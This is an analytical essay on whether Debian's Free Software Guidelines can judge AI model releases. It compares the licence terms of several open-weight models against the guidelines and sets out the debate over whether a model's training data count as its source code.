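# Can the Debian Free Software Guidelines Decide What Counts as Open-Weight AI?

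## The Debian guidelines and what a model release contains

The Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG) are ten criteria by which the Debian project decides whether a work is free. Debian's developers adopted them in 1997 for programs, and they fit AI models awkwardly. A company can publish a model under a licence as free as any in Debian, letting anyone use, change, sell and redistribute it, but withhold the text or images used to train it. People who know the guidelines well disagree about whether such a model is free. The disagreement reached Debian formally in April 2025, when the developer Mo Zhou proposed Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) on AI models. Zhou withdrew the proposal before any vote.

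### Debian, its Social Contract and the ten guidelines

Debian is a free operating system and also the group of volunteers who make it (Debian, 2022). In August 2026 the project had 1,045 voting members, whom it calls developers. It distributes the system as packages, each a program, a library or a set of files that a user can install with one command. The stable release is Debian 13, "trixie", which received its seventh update in September (Debian, 2026).

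The guidelines are the second half of the Social Contract, a short document that sets out the project's promises to its users. In the current version, Debian (2022) promises that the system and all its components will stay free, that the developers will give their own work back to the free software community, that they will keep their bug reports public, and that they will put the interests of users and of free software first. The fifth article acknowledges that some users need works that fail the guidelines, so Debian hosts those works without counting them as part of the system. Bruce Perens drafted the original text, the other developers revised it by email throughout June 1997, and the project ratified it on 5 July.

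The ten guidelines, in brief:

1. The licence may not stop anyone from selling or giving away the software as part of a larger collection, or demand a royalty for such a sale.
2. The program "must include source code", and the licence must allow people to distribute it both as source and in compiled form.
3. The licence must allow changed versions, and must let people distribute them under the original terms.
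4. The licence may require that changes to the source travel as separate patches, or that a changed version take another name, provided people may distribute software built from the changed source.
5. The licence may not discriminate against any person or group.
6. The licence may not rule out a field of use, such as business or genetic research.
7. The rights must pass to everyone who receives a copy, with no further licence to sign.
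8. The rights may not depend on the program's being part of Debian.
9. The licence may not put conditions on other software that happens to travel on the same disc.
10. The GPL, BSD and Artistic licences are examples of free licences.

Nine of the ten guidelines are rules, and the tenth is an illustration. Eight of the rules concern only the licence, so anyone can check them by reading it. The remaining rule, Guideline 2, requires looking inside the package and judging whether something is missing. Nearly all the difficulty with AI models comes from this rule.

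A change of wording elsewhere in the contract adds to the difficulty. Debian (1997) originally promised to keep the distribution "entirely free software" and referred to "programs" that fall short of the standard. The present text instead uses "components" and "works". This makes it hard to argue that a file of numbers is exempt from the guidelines because it is data and not software, since any component of Debian has to be free. Yet guideline 2 keeps its exact 1997 wording and still refers to a "program" and its "source code", so anyone applying it to a model must first work out what would count as the model's source code.

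The answer matters beyond Debian because the Open Source Definition is based on the guidelines. Perens later created it by removing the references to Debian, and most of its clauses still match Debian's almost word for word. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, uses the definition to judge whether a licence is open source.

### The archive and the people who decide

Debian sorts its packages into four areas under the rules in its Policy Manual (Debian, 2026; version 4.7.4.1, released in March). Only the area called main is the Debian distribution, and every package in it must comply with the guidelines and must build and run without anything from outside main. The contrib area holds packages that are free themselves but depend on something outside main. Packages that fail the guidelines, or that have patent or other legal problems, go in non-free. The fourth area, non-free-firmware,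 holds firmware, the software that a device such as a Wi-Fi card needs to work. Since a vote in 2022, Debian may include this firmware on its official installation media.

Debian's decision about a model therefore also affects the packages that depend on it. If every line of a photo-sorting program is free, but the program cannot sort anything without a model that Debian judges non-free, the rules in Debian's manual place the program in contrib, outside the distribution. The archive team wrote in 2020 that tests count as part of building a package and may use only what is in main, so the program's packager cannot rely on the model for testing either. Debian still publishes this rule in a list of reasons for rejecting packages. Users can still install a package in non-free from Debian's servers and report bugs in it, as long as its licence allows redistribution.

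New packages wait in a queue called NEW until a team has reviewed them. For most of Debian's history that team was the FTP Masters, who also ran the archive's machinery. On 26 October 2025 the Project Leader, Andreas Tille, gave the task to a separate team, the DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team. Joerg Jaspert maintained that the FTP Masters' old mandate still stood, but a mailing-list reply to him, *Re: New delegation for DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team* (2026), quotes Tille's announcement that the change revoked it. The new team has worked on its own since the start of 2026. According to the Debian Wiki's *The DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team*, its members accept or reject each new package. On its own page, Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue*, the team promises to name the guideline, licence conflict or breach of policy behind every rejection.

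Once the team has decided, the Project Leader cannot overrule it. The developers can, by a general resolution, which is a binding vote of them all. The constitution sets the thresholds by a formula. With *n* developers, let

Q = ½ √n

Any developer may propose a resolution if Q or five others sponsor it, whichever is fewer, where Q is half the square root of the number of developers. The quorum is 3Q, the number of voters who must prefer an option to "None of the above". With 1,045 developers, Q is about 16.2, so a resolution needs five sponsors and an option needs at least 49 such voters. Voters rank the options, and the one that beats each of the others head-to-head normally wins.

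Debian's developers can override the team or issue a statement of policy by a simple majority, but replacing the text of the Social Contract or the guidelines takes three votes to one. In the most recent resolution on AI, Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), developers chose in August 2026 among eight positions on contributors' use of AI tools. One would have written a ban into the Social Contract. It needed three to one and got 144 votes for and 257 against. The winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", beat "None of the above" by 281 to 126. The vote left open whether a model is itself free, but the same thresholds would apply to that question. Debian could adopt an official reading of "source code" for models by a simple majority, whereas a new guideline for models would need three times as many supporters as opponents. If somebody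 objected that the reading amounted to rewriting the guidelines, the Project Secretary would have to rule on it.

### How a model comes about

A spam filter is about the smallest model that has all the relevant parts. Its author collects 50,000 emails and marks each one as spam or not spam. These are the training data. The filter attaches a number, a weight, to every word, and scores a message by adding up the weights of the words in it:

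score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the number of times word *i* occurs in the message, wᵢ is the weight of that word, and b is a fixed starting value. A score above zero means spam. At first every weight is zero and the filter is useless. A second program, the training code, then runs through the emails one by one and corrects the weights after each:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η (y − ŷ) xᵢ

In this rule, y is 1 if the author marked the message as spam and 0 if not, ŷ is the filter's prediction, coded the same way, and η is a small step, say 0.1. When the prediction is right, y − ŷ is zero and the weights don't change. When the filter lets through a spam message that contains the word "prize" twice, the weight of "prize" goes up by 0.2. After many passes over the 50,000 emails, the filter makes few mistakes, and the code saves the weights to a file.

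The neural networks usually called "AI models" are made the same way on a vastly larger scale. They can have billions of weights in many layers, and the rule for correcting the weights uses calculus. With so many weights, and no single one standing for a word, nobody can read the file and see what the model does. The model's architecture is the plan of the calculation, and together with the weights it determines how the model behaves.

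Suppose a hospital installs the filter and finds that it throws out real mail, because doctors write about drugs that spammers also advertise. The hospital's technician loads the finished weights, runs the correction rule over 300 of the hospital's own emails, and saves the result. This further training of a finished model on new data is called fine-tuning. The technician does not need the original 50,000 emails, and could not easily get them, since they are other people's private mail.

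The author of the filter can release any combination of four parts, and what a recipient can do depends on which.

| Part | To run the filter | To fine-tune it | To train it again from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that scores messages | needed | needed | needed |
| Weights | needed | needed | not needed |
| Training code | not needed | needed, or a substitute | needed |
| The 50,000 emails | not needed | not needed | needed |

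During Debian's debate, Gerardo, a self-described newcomer to AI, compared AI with ordinary software in *Re: A Different Take on AI*. With ordinary software, users need only the binary, the compiled program, to run it, and the source to exercise the "four freedoms" to run, study, change and share it. AI adds a training dataset and a model. Users need the binary and the model to run the system. To exercise the freedoms, they need the source and, Gerardo wrote, "may or may not need the training dataset". *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)*, a 2025 SFSCON talk, likewise treats training data as a new component beside the program code.

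An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, so no guidelines are needed to identify one. Whether the model is *free* is a separate question. If the author of the spam filter puts the weights on a website but forbids commercial use, the filter is open-weight but not free, because it breaks guideline 6. If the licence allows everything but the author withholds the emails, the filter is open-weight and people dispute whether it is free. Publishing the emails too, under an equally free licence, would settle that dispute. Journalists and companies often call all three versions "open". Some groups have started to write formal definitions of open weights that require more than a download, but in its ordinary sense the term implies nothing about the licence or the data. At most, the DFSG could identify which open-weight models are also free.

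### "Source code" and "preferred form for modification"

The DFSG use the term "source code" without defining it. Much of the argument depends on a definition from the GNU General Public License (GPL), which Richard Stallman wrote for the free software movement in 1989. The GPL defines the source code of a work as the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it. For ordinary programs, this mainly stops companies from passing off scrambled or machine-made code as source, because no programmer would choose to work on such code.

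Stefano Zacchiroli pointed this out to other Debian developers in May 2025, and added that the phrase did not come from the Open Source Definition either. The definition's present text contradicts that second claim. The second clause of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) begins with Debian's sentence, then requires "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program" and excludes deliberately obscured code and the output of a translator. Another developer, wRAR, replied to Zacchiroli in *Re: Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* that Debian itself uses the phrase outside the context of any particular licence.

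Debian has for years used the GPL's idea of a preferred form of modification in practice, though the phrase is not in its rules. The Policy Manual refers readers to the archive team's list of reasons for rejection as the project's "current working interpretation" of the guidelines. Under that list, a package fails if it contains compressed JavaScript without the original, because the compressed file is not the preferred form of modification. A build tool called waf usually arrives as a script with an archive packed inside it as a blob, and the team says this "fails the DFSG" for the same reason. The oldest dated entries on the list are from 2005, and it was last revised in October 2020. The team that wrote it no longer reviews new packages, so the list's authority over a new kind of work is somewhat uncertain.

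The choice of wording makes no difference for a C program, but it does for the spam filter. In the everyday sense of source code, the material from which a machine produced the file, the filter's source is the emails and the training code. But if source code means the form that people prefer to modify, it may well be the weights, because the hospital's technician started from those.

### What a workable test has to do

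A test for models is workable if outsiders can apply it, different people applying it reach the same verdict, some useful models pass it, and it separates releases in a way that matters to users.

Outsiders have only what the author has published. If the filter's author writes that the training data were "publicly available emails", nobody else can confirm it, but anyone can see whether the emails are in the package.

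Getting different people to reach the same decision under the guidelines is less of a problem inside Debian than outside it, because Debian has a team that makes the decision and a vote that can overrule the team. A university or government office that used the guidelines to choose models would have neither, and would have to rely on the text alone.

The test should pass at least some useful models, because if every model worth using fails, the result doesn't help anyone choose between them. A test that most models fail may still be working as intended. Debian has always excluded software that many people rely on, and the non-free area exists for that reason.

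The hospital's needs are a fair guide to what matters to users. The test draws a useful distinction if the hospital's technician can do something with a filter that passes but not with one that fails, such as inspect it for other people's letters or rebuild it without them. If the technician can do exactly the same things with both, the hospital has no reason to care which one passes.

These demands conflict. A rule that the package must include the training data is easy to check and leaves little to argue about, but very few models may satisfy it. A rule that the package must contain whatever people prefer to modify would admit many more models, but people would have to agree on whose preferences count and for which modifications.

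## The undisputed part of the test: licence conditions

People can check a model's licence against the guidelines much as they would a program's, except for guideline 2, which covers source code. The sides in Debian's 2025 debate took this for granted. Zhou's proposal dealt with models "released under DFSG-compatible license" but without their training data or training program. Zhou assumed that the licence was fine and objected to the missing data and program. In the resolution, Debian even calls the release of useful models under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, two standard software licences that allow almost everything, "a generous act".

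A rival text from the same month, *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025), was much harsher about training but required only "the same level" of freedom that Debian requires of other works. A model without a suitable licence allowing distribution would not qualify even for non-free. The view that weights can themselves be source removes the objection under guideline 2, but the other rules still apply.

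Not all models have a free licence, though. When Zhou was drafting the proposal, Jamie, a participant on the mailing list, warned that Zhou's list of Apache and MIT releases "might mislead a reader into believing all weights are licensed freely". Several well-known models have licence conditions that Debian would reject in any program.

### The licences

Meta wrote its own terms for its Llama models. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) incorporates a second document, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which lists forbidden uses. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, popularised another approach, OpenRAIL ("RAIL" stands for Responsible AI Licences). TechnoLlama's *the ai revolution is now open source* describes OpenRAIL licences as written specifically for machine learning and giving royalty-free access. They also forbid specified harmful uses.

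LG's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2* covers its EXAONE 4.0 model. In July 2026, LG AI Research released LG's newest large model, the 750-billion-weight K-EXAONE 2.0, under Apache 2.0 instead.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI also released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and wrote a stricter licence for it than for the previous model, K2. According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), K2 had a "modified MIT" licence that added only a requirement for very large businesses to display the model's name. K3's licence added a second condition and dropped the reference to MIT. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Because Moonshot has changed its terms between models before, a verdict on K3's licence may not hold for K3.1 Pro.

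Other companies use ordinary software licences. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek had its own licence for V3 but uses MIT for V4 Pro and V4 Flash, according to Alibaba Cloud's list of model licences, *开源模型协议条款说明*.

Debian's *DFSG and Software License FAQ (Draft)* is the most useful guide to how Debian developers read such terms. It is an unofficial, non-binding draft on a developer's page, written when Debian had a little over 10,000 packages, but it discusses nearly every kind of clause that AI companies now put in model licences.

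### Selling and changing the model (guidelines 1 and 3)

Guideline 1 protects, for example, a vendor who sells Debian on USB sticks. OpenAI describes Apache 2.0 as allowing "broad use, modification, and redistribution, including commercial use", so the vendor can include gpt-oss. The OpenRAIL licences also require no royalty. LG forbids using EXAONE "for any commercial purposes", which includes selling it on the USB sticks, so its licence breaks guideline 1.

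Whether the Llama and Kimi licences meet guideline 1 is less obvious. The guideline forbids a licence to stop anyone from selling the work in a collection. Meta grants a royalty-free right to copy and distribute Llama, and Moonshot AI allows people to "sell copies" of Kimi, so most vendors would have no trouble with either licence. But both companies withhold rights from certain businesses.

Guideline 3 covers modified versions, which for a model usually means fine-tuned ones. The hospital's technician from the spam-filter example could fine-tune a Llama, Kimi or OpenRAIL model and share the result. LG's terms for EXAONE break guideline 3. LG allows changes only if people use them "exclusively for research and educational purposes", so the technician could not use a fine-tuned EXAONE to sort the hospital's daily mail. LG also claims ownership of every modified version. Under the older EXAONE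 3.5 licence, it even claimed the text that users generated, as Jamie complained. LG has since given up its claim to the output, though it still forbids commercial use of it.

Meta and LG also control names. If someone distributes a model made from Llama, or trained on text that Llama produced, its name must start with "Llama". LG requires a modified model's name to start with "EXAONE". Guideline 4 lets an author require a changed version to take a different name from the original, so that nobody confuses the two. The guidelines don't mention the opposite requirement, which Meta and LG impose. Meta's rule about output is even more unusual by the standards of ordinary software, because it controls the names of things people make with the product. Guideline 9, on other software, doesn't quite cover this rule, because it applies only to software distributed along with the licensed work.

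### Who may use the model (guideline 5)

A company needs Meta's permission to use Llama 4 if its products had "greater than 700 million monthly active users" in the month before the release. Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion". The Llama 3.2 licence has the same threshold. A company that passes 700 million later keeps its rights, because only the count at the release date matters. In effect, the clause excludes a fixed set of large companies without naming them, which conflicts with Guideline 5's ban on discrimination against any person or group.

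Meta's use policy also withholds the licence's main grant of rights from people domiciled in the European Union and companies based there when a model is multimodal, meaning that it handles images as well as text. This clearly breaches guideline 5. Meta says a company from outside the EU may still sell products containing the models to European customers. So a hospital in Lyon could buy a diagnostic tool that an American firm had built on Llama 4, but its own technician would have no right to fine-tune the weights, and a French university that mirrors Debian's archive would have no right to host them. A participant in the Open Source Initiative's forum quoted this clause in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* as a reason to stop calling Llama 4 open source.

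Moonshot's clause concerns companies that run a "Model as a Service" business, which means giving others access to a language model with real control over its inputs or fine-tuning. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars from all sources over any twelve months, it "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using K3 commercially. For example, a web-hosting company with 25 million dollars in annual revenue, including 100,000 from renting out access to language models, would need an agreement before putting K3 into a chatbot for its customers. A competitor with the same revenue that had never rented out a model would not need one. Moonshot exempts internal use and anything accessed through its own products or certified partners.

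Debian's developers accept giving some people extra rights if everyone already has the full set. The example in Debian's draft FAQ is a program under the GPL whose author also lets schoolteachers distribute it without the source. Moonshot, by contrast, gives most people the full set but withholds some rights from the companies most likely to compete with it.

### What people may use it for (guideline 6)

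Guideline 6 rules out limits on the field of use. LG's licence for EXAONE permits use "solely for research and educational purposes", which is enough for the model to fail the test.

Meta's policy forbids many things that are already illegal, such as fraud and human trafficking, but it also excludes entire fields of lawful work. Users may not use Llama 4 for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" or to operate critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery. An engineer may not use it to help run a waterworks, for example.

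Stable Diffusion's list of forbidden uses, *Attachment A*, is shorter. It includes "fully automated decision making that adversely impacts an individual’s legal rights", which could cover a benefits office that used the model to reject claims. SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* explains that anyone who distributes a fine-tuned version has to keep the restrictions. A compatible licence, the Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*, states in its preamble that the section on prohibited uses makes it "not a free software license". The project advises against using the licence for anything except derivatives of Stable Diffusion.

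Even a duty to obey the law may be a problem. Moonshot requires users of K3 to comply with applicable laws. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) announces the models under both Apache 2.0 and a usage policy. OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* is two sentences long, and its only obligation is that by using the model "you agree to comply with all applicable law". OpenAI's help pages describe the rights under Apache 2.0 as "subject to" that policy.

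Debian's draft FAQ rejects a condition that users obey American export law, because it would bind people outside the United States who might not otherwise fall under that law. It recommends a warning instead. A condition that users obey "applicable law" is milder, since that law already binds them. But a dissident who used gpt-oss to write banned leaflets would breach OpenAI's terms as well as the law.

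This matters for gpt-oss only if OpenAI's policy is part of the licence, which an Apache 2.0 label does not settle. In *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a comment on the news site LWN, smcv (2025) points out that Debian judges whether software is free, not whether licences are. Debian once removed the mail program Pine, despite its MIT-style licence, because the copyright holder maintained that the licence did not allow people to distribute modified copies. If OpenAI insisted that its policy limited the Apache grant, Debian would have a precedent for accepting that interpretation. If OpenAI treats the policy as a reminder, gpt-oss passes every licence guideline. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Alibaba Cloud lists simply as MIT, is a clearer example.

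### Passing the rights on (guidelines 7 and 8)

Guideline 7 requires that everyone who receives a copy gets the rights without needing a further licence. The large companies that have to apply to Meta, the model hosts that have to apply to Moonshot, and any business that wants to use EXAONE all need a further licence. OpenRAIL passes because its rights, along with its restrictions, come with the copy.

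LG's EXAONE licence is also "revocable". LG can end it "with or without cause", after which users must destroy their copies. It can also change the terms by posting new ones on its website, which users are responsible for checking. No guideline expressly forbids this, but two thought experiments in Debian's draft FAQ rule it out. In one, the author falls under the control of an evil corporation and tries to take away the users' freedoms, which a free licence must prevent. In the other, a castaway with a solar-powered computer must be able to comply with the licence without contacting anyone, and so could not check LG's website for new terms.

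Under Guideline 8, the rights may not depend on whether the program is part of Debian. None of these licences mentions Debian, so all satisfy the guideline as written. Meta's and Moonshot's licences are harder to reconcile with the broader principle that rights should not depend on how someone receives a copy. Meta lifts its 700-million rule for people who receive Llama inside a finished product, and Moonshot lifts its conditions for those who go through its certified partners. Anyone who then used the model outside the product or without the partner could lose rights they had before.

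The verdicts in the table are readings of the licences' wording, and not rulings by Debian.

| Licence (model) | 1: sale in a collection | 3: changed versions | 5: persons and groups | 6: fields of use | 7: no further licence | 8: not tied to Debian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Community License (Llama 4) | breaks, for excluded parties | meets, with a naming duty | breaks | breaks | breaks | meets as written |
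| OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion) | meets | meets | meets | breaks | meets | meets |
| EXAONE 1.2-NC (EXAONE 4.0) | breaks | breaks | meets | breaks | breaks | meets |
| Kimi K3 License (Kimi K3) | breaks, for large model hosts | meets | breaks | breaks | breaks | meets as written |
| Apache 2.0 with usage policy (gpt-oss) | meets | meets | meets | meets, if the policy is not a condition | meets | meets |
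| MIT (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | meets | meets | meets | meets | meets | meets |
| Apache 2.0 (K-EXAONE 2.0) | meets | meets | meets | meets | meets | meets |

A model whose licence fails this part of the test could still go into Debian's non-free section if Debian is allowed to redistribute it, as Debian's *License information* confirms. EXAONE might not qualify even for non-free, because LG permits distribution in one clause and prohibits "external distribution" without written consent in the next.

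### The case for restricting use

The companies say they restrict use because models can do harm. Meta writes above its list of prohibited uses, "We want everyone to use Llama 4 safely and responsibly." OpenRAIL licences were meant to balance openness with responsibility by letting people study, adapt and sell the model but not use it to exploit children or spread harmful falsehoods. This argument is stronger for a model than for a text editor, since a capable model can help an unskilled person do something dangerous, and its maker cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. It does not justify LG's ban on commercial use or Moonshot's revenue threshold, which protect a business.

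Debian makes no exception for well-intentioned restrictions on use. Its draft FAQ explains that the non-discrimination rules exist to prevent bans on use by, among others, people "building weapons of mass destruction". When an imaginary company with excellent motives asks for just one small exception, the FAQ answers "No" and gives a practical reason. If Debian made an exception for just one package in a hundred, its users would have to study about a hundred unusual licences, each with its own definition of misuse, before they could safely use the system.

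Fedora, a Linux distribution backed by the company Red Hat, also refuses such licences. Its public list, *Not-Allowed Licenses*, includes the JSON License, a software licence with a clause requiring that people use the software for good and not evil. Weimer (2022) cited that licence on Fedora's legal mailing list as an example of a field-of-use restriction. Distributions were rejecting well-meant conditions of this kind before anyone attached one to a set of AI model weights.

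The restrictions may also not work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), who are themselves worried about the misuse of open models, judge in *Beyond the Binary* that licence terms are often hard to enforce. Their example is the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite Meta's explicit ban. If they are right, the restrictions mainly affect people who read and obey licences, such as the waterworks engineer. A defender could reply that an imperfect rule still deters some people and gives the maker grounds to act against those it can reach. That may well be true, and it is an argument for a different rule, but OpenRAIL still does not comply with guideline 6.

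In an analysis of the RAIL licences, SonarSource suggested a less legal test of openness, which is whether people are actually collaborating around a project. Stable Diffusion and the language model BLOOM already had healthy communities, so they were open by that measure. SonarSource added that communities can also form on flawed legal foundations. A community is evidence that the restrictions do not bother most users, but the guidelines are meant to protect any user they do bother.

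### Fedora's refusal of the Llama licence

Fedora lists the licence from Meta's original Llama repository as refused. Its *LicenseRef-Llama-2.toml* (2023), which Richard Fontana of Red Hat edited that October, identifies this as the licence for Llama 2. In *Packaging Weights/Pre-trained models for PyTorch*, kaitlynabdo asked Fedora's engineering committee whether the project could distribute trained models at all. One reply cited the Llama decision as proof that Fedora's legal team has to check every model licence. Another participant treated weights as ordinary content and saw no obstacle to distributing those under Apache 2.0.

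Fedora applies its own criteria, not Debian's, and lists its verdict on Llama without the reasoning. The verdict covers Llama 2 but not later versions. Still, a second distribution's own legal reviewers rejected a Llama licence, as one would expect for Llama 4 under Debian's guidelines.

### Whether anyone can license weights

So far we have assumed that the companies own something they can license. According to Debian's draft FAQ, a copyright licence exists to "grant permissions to do things that would otherwise be forbidden". If copyright does not cover weights, it does not restrict what people do with them, so the companies have no permissions to grant.

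There is a serious argument that copyright does not protect a model's weights. Copyright protects what a person expresses. The spam filter's developer wrote the training code and collected the emails, but nobody decided how much the word "prize" should count; that number was calculated during training. A compiled program is also machine output, but it is a translation of code that a person wrote, and the programmer's copyright survives the translation, whereas weights are not a translation of anything the developer wrote. On the other side, the developer chose the data, designed the architecture and decided when the result was good enough, and all of those choices affected the numbers. Courts will have to decide whether that is enough, and their answers may differ between countries.

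The licences differ in the legal basis they state. The BigScience OpenRAIL-M licence, as AboutCode reproduces it, says that "copyright and patent grants apply to the Model". Meta grants rights under its "intellectual property or other rights" without specifying which, and adds that anyone who uses any part of Llama agrees to be bound. LG describes its text as a binding agreement that takes effect on downloading. But a contract binds only the people who enter into it. If weights have no copyright, an engineer who downloads EXAONE from LG has agreed to LG's terms, but a friend who copies the file from the engineer may not have agreed to anything. OpenRAIL's use restrictions, which are supposed to follow the model from one person to the next, would weaken in the same way.

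In the discussion that kaitlynabdo started, a colleague recalled Red Hat's lawyers telling them in private that Fedora already trusts software projects to license their own content, and that weights are no different. This second-hand account indicates how a distribution might behave, but it does not settle the legal question.

Weights may instead be subject to many people's copyrights. According to the *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models*, generative AI works like "a lossy compression followed by decompression", so its output derives from the works it was trained on, and a model must comply with the licences of all of them. If so, DeepSeek's MIT licence covers only DeepSeek's share of the rights, and thousands of writers and photographers hold the rest. Reading the model's licence would then not be enough to check even guideline 1, because a company cannot license rights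 it does not own. Someone would also have to examine the training data, which brings back the disputed part of the test.

If nobody owns copyright in the weights, however, Llama 4 could in principle pass every licence guideline whatever terms Meta had written, because the draft FAQ treats public-domain software as free. Debian would be unlikely to accept it on that basis, because volunteers mirror the archive in many countries and the weights would have to be unprotected in all of them. One proposal in Debian's 2026 vote on language models said that the project's rules "require absolute clarity for licensing and copyright". The proposal was about text and code written by AI, but the same requirement would apply to weights.

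A cautious distributor will therefore read the licence as if copyright existed. A model under MIT or Apache 2.0 passes whether the company owns the copyright or nobody does. Llama 4 and EXAONE 4.0 pass only if nobody does, and then only for people who have not agreed to the terms. An absence of copyright would most weaken licences like the GPL, which use it to make people share their changes. Without copyright, anyone could improve weights released under such a licence and keep the result secret.

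## The view that training data are the source

A model under a free licence must still meet guideline 2, which requires source code. One group of Debian developers holds that a model's source code is the training data and the program that produced its weights. On this view, a company that publishes only the weights has published a binary without its source.

### The ToxicCandy model

Mo Zhou raised the question on Debian's development list in 2018, but the discussion ended without a conclusion. A year later Zhou was looking at nltk_data, a collection of datasets and trained models. Two popular Python toolkits for analysing language need it for most of their functions. Zhou decided to write a draft policy first, and announced it in *Bits from /me* in May 2019.

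The draft sorted trained models into three classes. Broadly, a Free Model has a free licence and free training data. A ToxicCandy Model also has a free licence, but its training data are non-free or unknown. A Non-free Model meets any of several conditions, the first of which is also non-free or unknown training data. Ben Hutchings (2019) quoted the last two definitions to Zhou and asked whether one class was a subset of the other. The answer matters because Debian's archive separates free works from non-free ones, and Debian would eventually have to put a ToxicCandy Model in one part or the other.

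A participant replied in June that the name "ToxicCandy" also made a bad impression and might keep people from deciding rationally. Zhou, the rule's main advocate, kept the name but continued to revise the policy. In July, in *Preparing: ML-Policy* (2019), Zhou split off a class of "Sourceless" models, which do no serious harm if they misbehave, and hoped to merge the text into Debian's Policy Manual. In April 2020 Zhou announced in *Quick Bits* that the extra class was gone because it complicated things. The new version had a whitelist that made exceptions for some ToxicCandy models, so that "we won't kill things like the input methods". Input methods let people type Chinese or Japanese on an ordinary keyboard, and some use a trained model to rank their suggestions.

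Debian never adopted the policy. In October 2024, Zhou still considered ToxicCandy the policy's most important concept. The Open Source Initiative was then finishing its Open Source AI Definition, which requires a detailed description of the training data but not the data themselves. Another contributor supported Zhou, saying that secret training data were wrong for Debian's main archive and that the Initiative's approach was a "substantial weakening of the DFSG".

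### The resolution of April 2025

Debian opened formal discussion of Zhou's resolution on 21 April 2025. The resolution's only option, Proposal A, held that models with a free licence but "without original training data or program" do not comply with the guidelines and cannot enter main. Zhou left open whether they could go into non-free.

The resolution needed five sponsors and got eight: François Mazen, Timo Röhling, Matthias Urlichs, Christian Kastner, Boyuan Yang, Gunnar Wolf, Carsten Leonhardt and Andrea Pappacoda. Wolf wrote that Debian "cannot magically extend DFSG-freeness" to a binary it has no way to recreate just because more and more people are likely to use such software. He added that users who wanted such models could download them elsewhere, or perhaps from Debian's non-free section.

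### Compiling Emacs and training a model

Zhou gave five reasons in an appendix on Debian's website. The simplest is a comparison with Emacs, a text editor written in the language C. The compiler gcc reads a file called emacs.c and turns it into the program people run. The source is emacs.c, not the finished program. Zhou argues that in training, the data correspond to emacs.c, the training program to gcc, and the weights to the finished editor. On this view, anyone who wants to study and edit the model as its author does needs the data and the training program, not "a pile of matrices and vectors".

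The comparison seems accurate about where weights come from, but it is less convincing about how people modify programs and models. A programmer who wants to change Emacs edits emacs.c and recompiles it within minutes. The developer of a large model often changes its behaviour by fine-tuning the weights, because retraining from scratch costs too much. If source code means the preferred form for modification, Zhou also has to show that the weights are not that form.

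Zhou argues that fine-tuning is only one kind of modification. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains a small set of additional weights and needs none of the original data. But someone may want to add a language by changing the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model works with. Others may want to enlarge the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, or alter the architecture. Zhou says the weights alone are not enough for such changes.

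Suppose the hospital's technician wants the spam filter to count pairs of words, so that "free prize" weighs more than "free" and "prize" apart. The file has no weights for pairs, and the technician can't compute most of them from the hospital's own 300 emails because most pairs never appear there. With the original 50,000 emails, the technician could change a few lines of the training program and run it again. Zhou complains that treating fine-tuning as the only modification that counts excludes a minority of expert users. Free software has always protected such users, even though most people who run a program like Emacs never edit emacs.c.

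The technician could collect 50,000 other emails instead, but Zhou argues that this would make a different filter. Zhou defines reproducing a model as producing one with very similar or identical behaviour, and says a model built from substitute data is only "a mimic of the original work". That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the technician can't build a useful filter, because someone who wants a filter that counts pairs may not care whether it matches the old one. Experiments are needed to find out how much people can achieve with the weights and their own data.

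Zhou's remaining reasons concern security and study. When an ordinary program has a security hole, a Debian developer can read the few lines of source changed to fix it and see what the fix does. When a model has one, its author releases a new weights file, and the difference between the two files is a long list of numbers. Zhou concludes that only the original author can understand the fix or make one "at the fundamental level". The same applies to a model that discriminates against a group of people.

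Nobody can tell by studying the weights alone whether the model's author trained the model on code under the GPL, or whether the model will repeat some of that code without the licence. Zhou deliberately left aside whether such copying is lawful, arguing that people should be able to check the licences of the data in either case. If a protected work got into the data by accident, the model's author could easily delete it, but removing its influence from the finished weights is much harder.

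### Source as something people can audit

Russ Allbery, another Debian developer, eventually came to a similar view. Allbery once maintained Debian's backgammon program, gnubg, whose neural network comes without training data, and admitted to not having given this much thought, in a remark that Pappacoda quoted at SFSCON. Allbery (2025) wrote that Debian has not historically applied guideline 2 to the training data of models, and that this may even be correct, but it is "certainly not obvious to me from the wording of the DFSG". Debian requires the source for everything else in main to be in main too, and does not accept a promise that it exists somewhere.

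Allbery later set out three concerns, the first of which is source. Allbery accepts the GPL's test, the preferred form for modification, but also wants source to be auditable and to show people, or their tools, how somebody made the work. Weights are good enough for some modifications, but they don't show how the author chose to label the data. If the hospital's technician looks up "raffle" in the spam filter, the file gives a number, while the training emails might show that the author had marked every charity raffle as spam.

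This argument is stronger than the one about modification because it doesn't depend on what people prefer to modify. If everyone who changed a model did so by fine-tuning, the weights would meet the GPL's test but still fail Allbery's. The argument's weakness is that the guidelines never mention auditing. Allbery calls this test a "personal definition" of source code, and a developer could reject it without contradicting the Social Contract.

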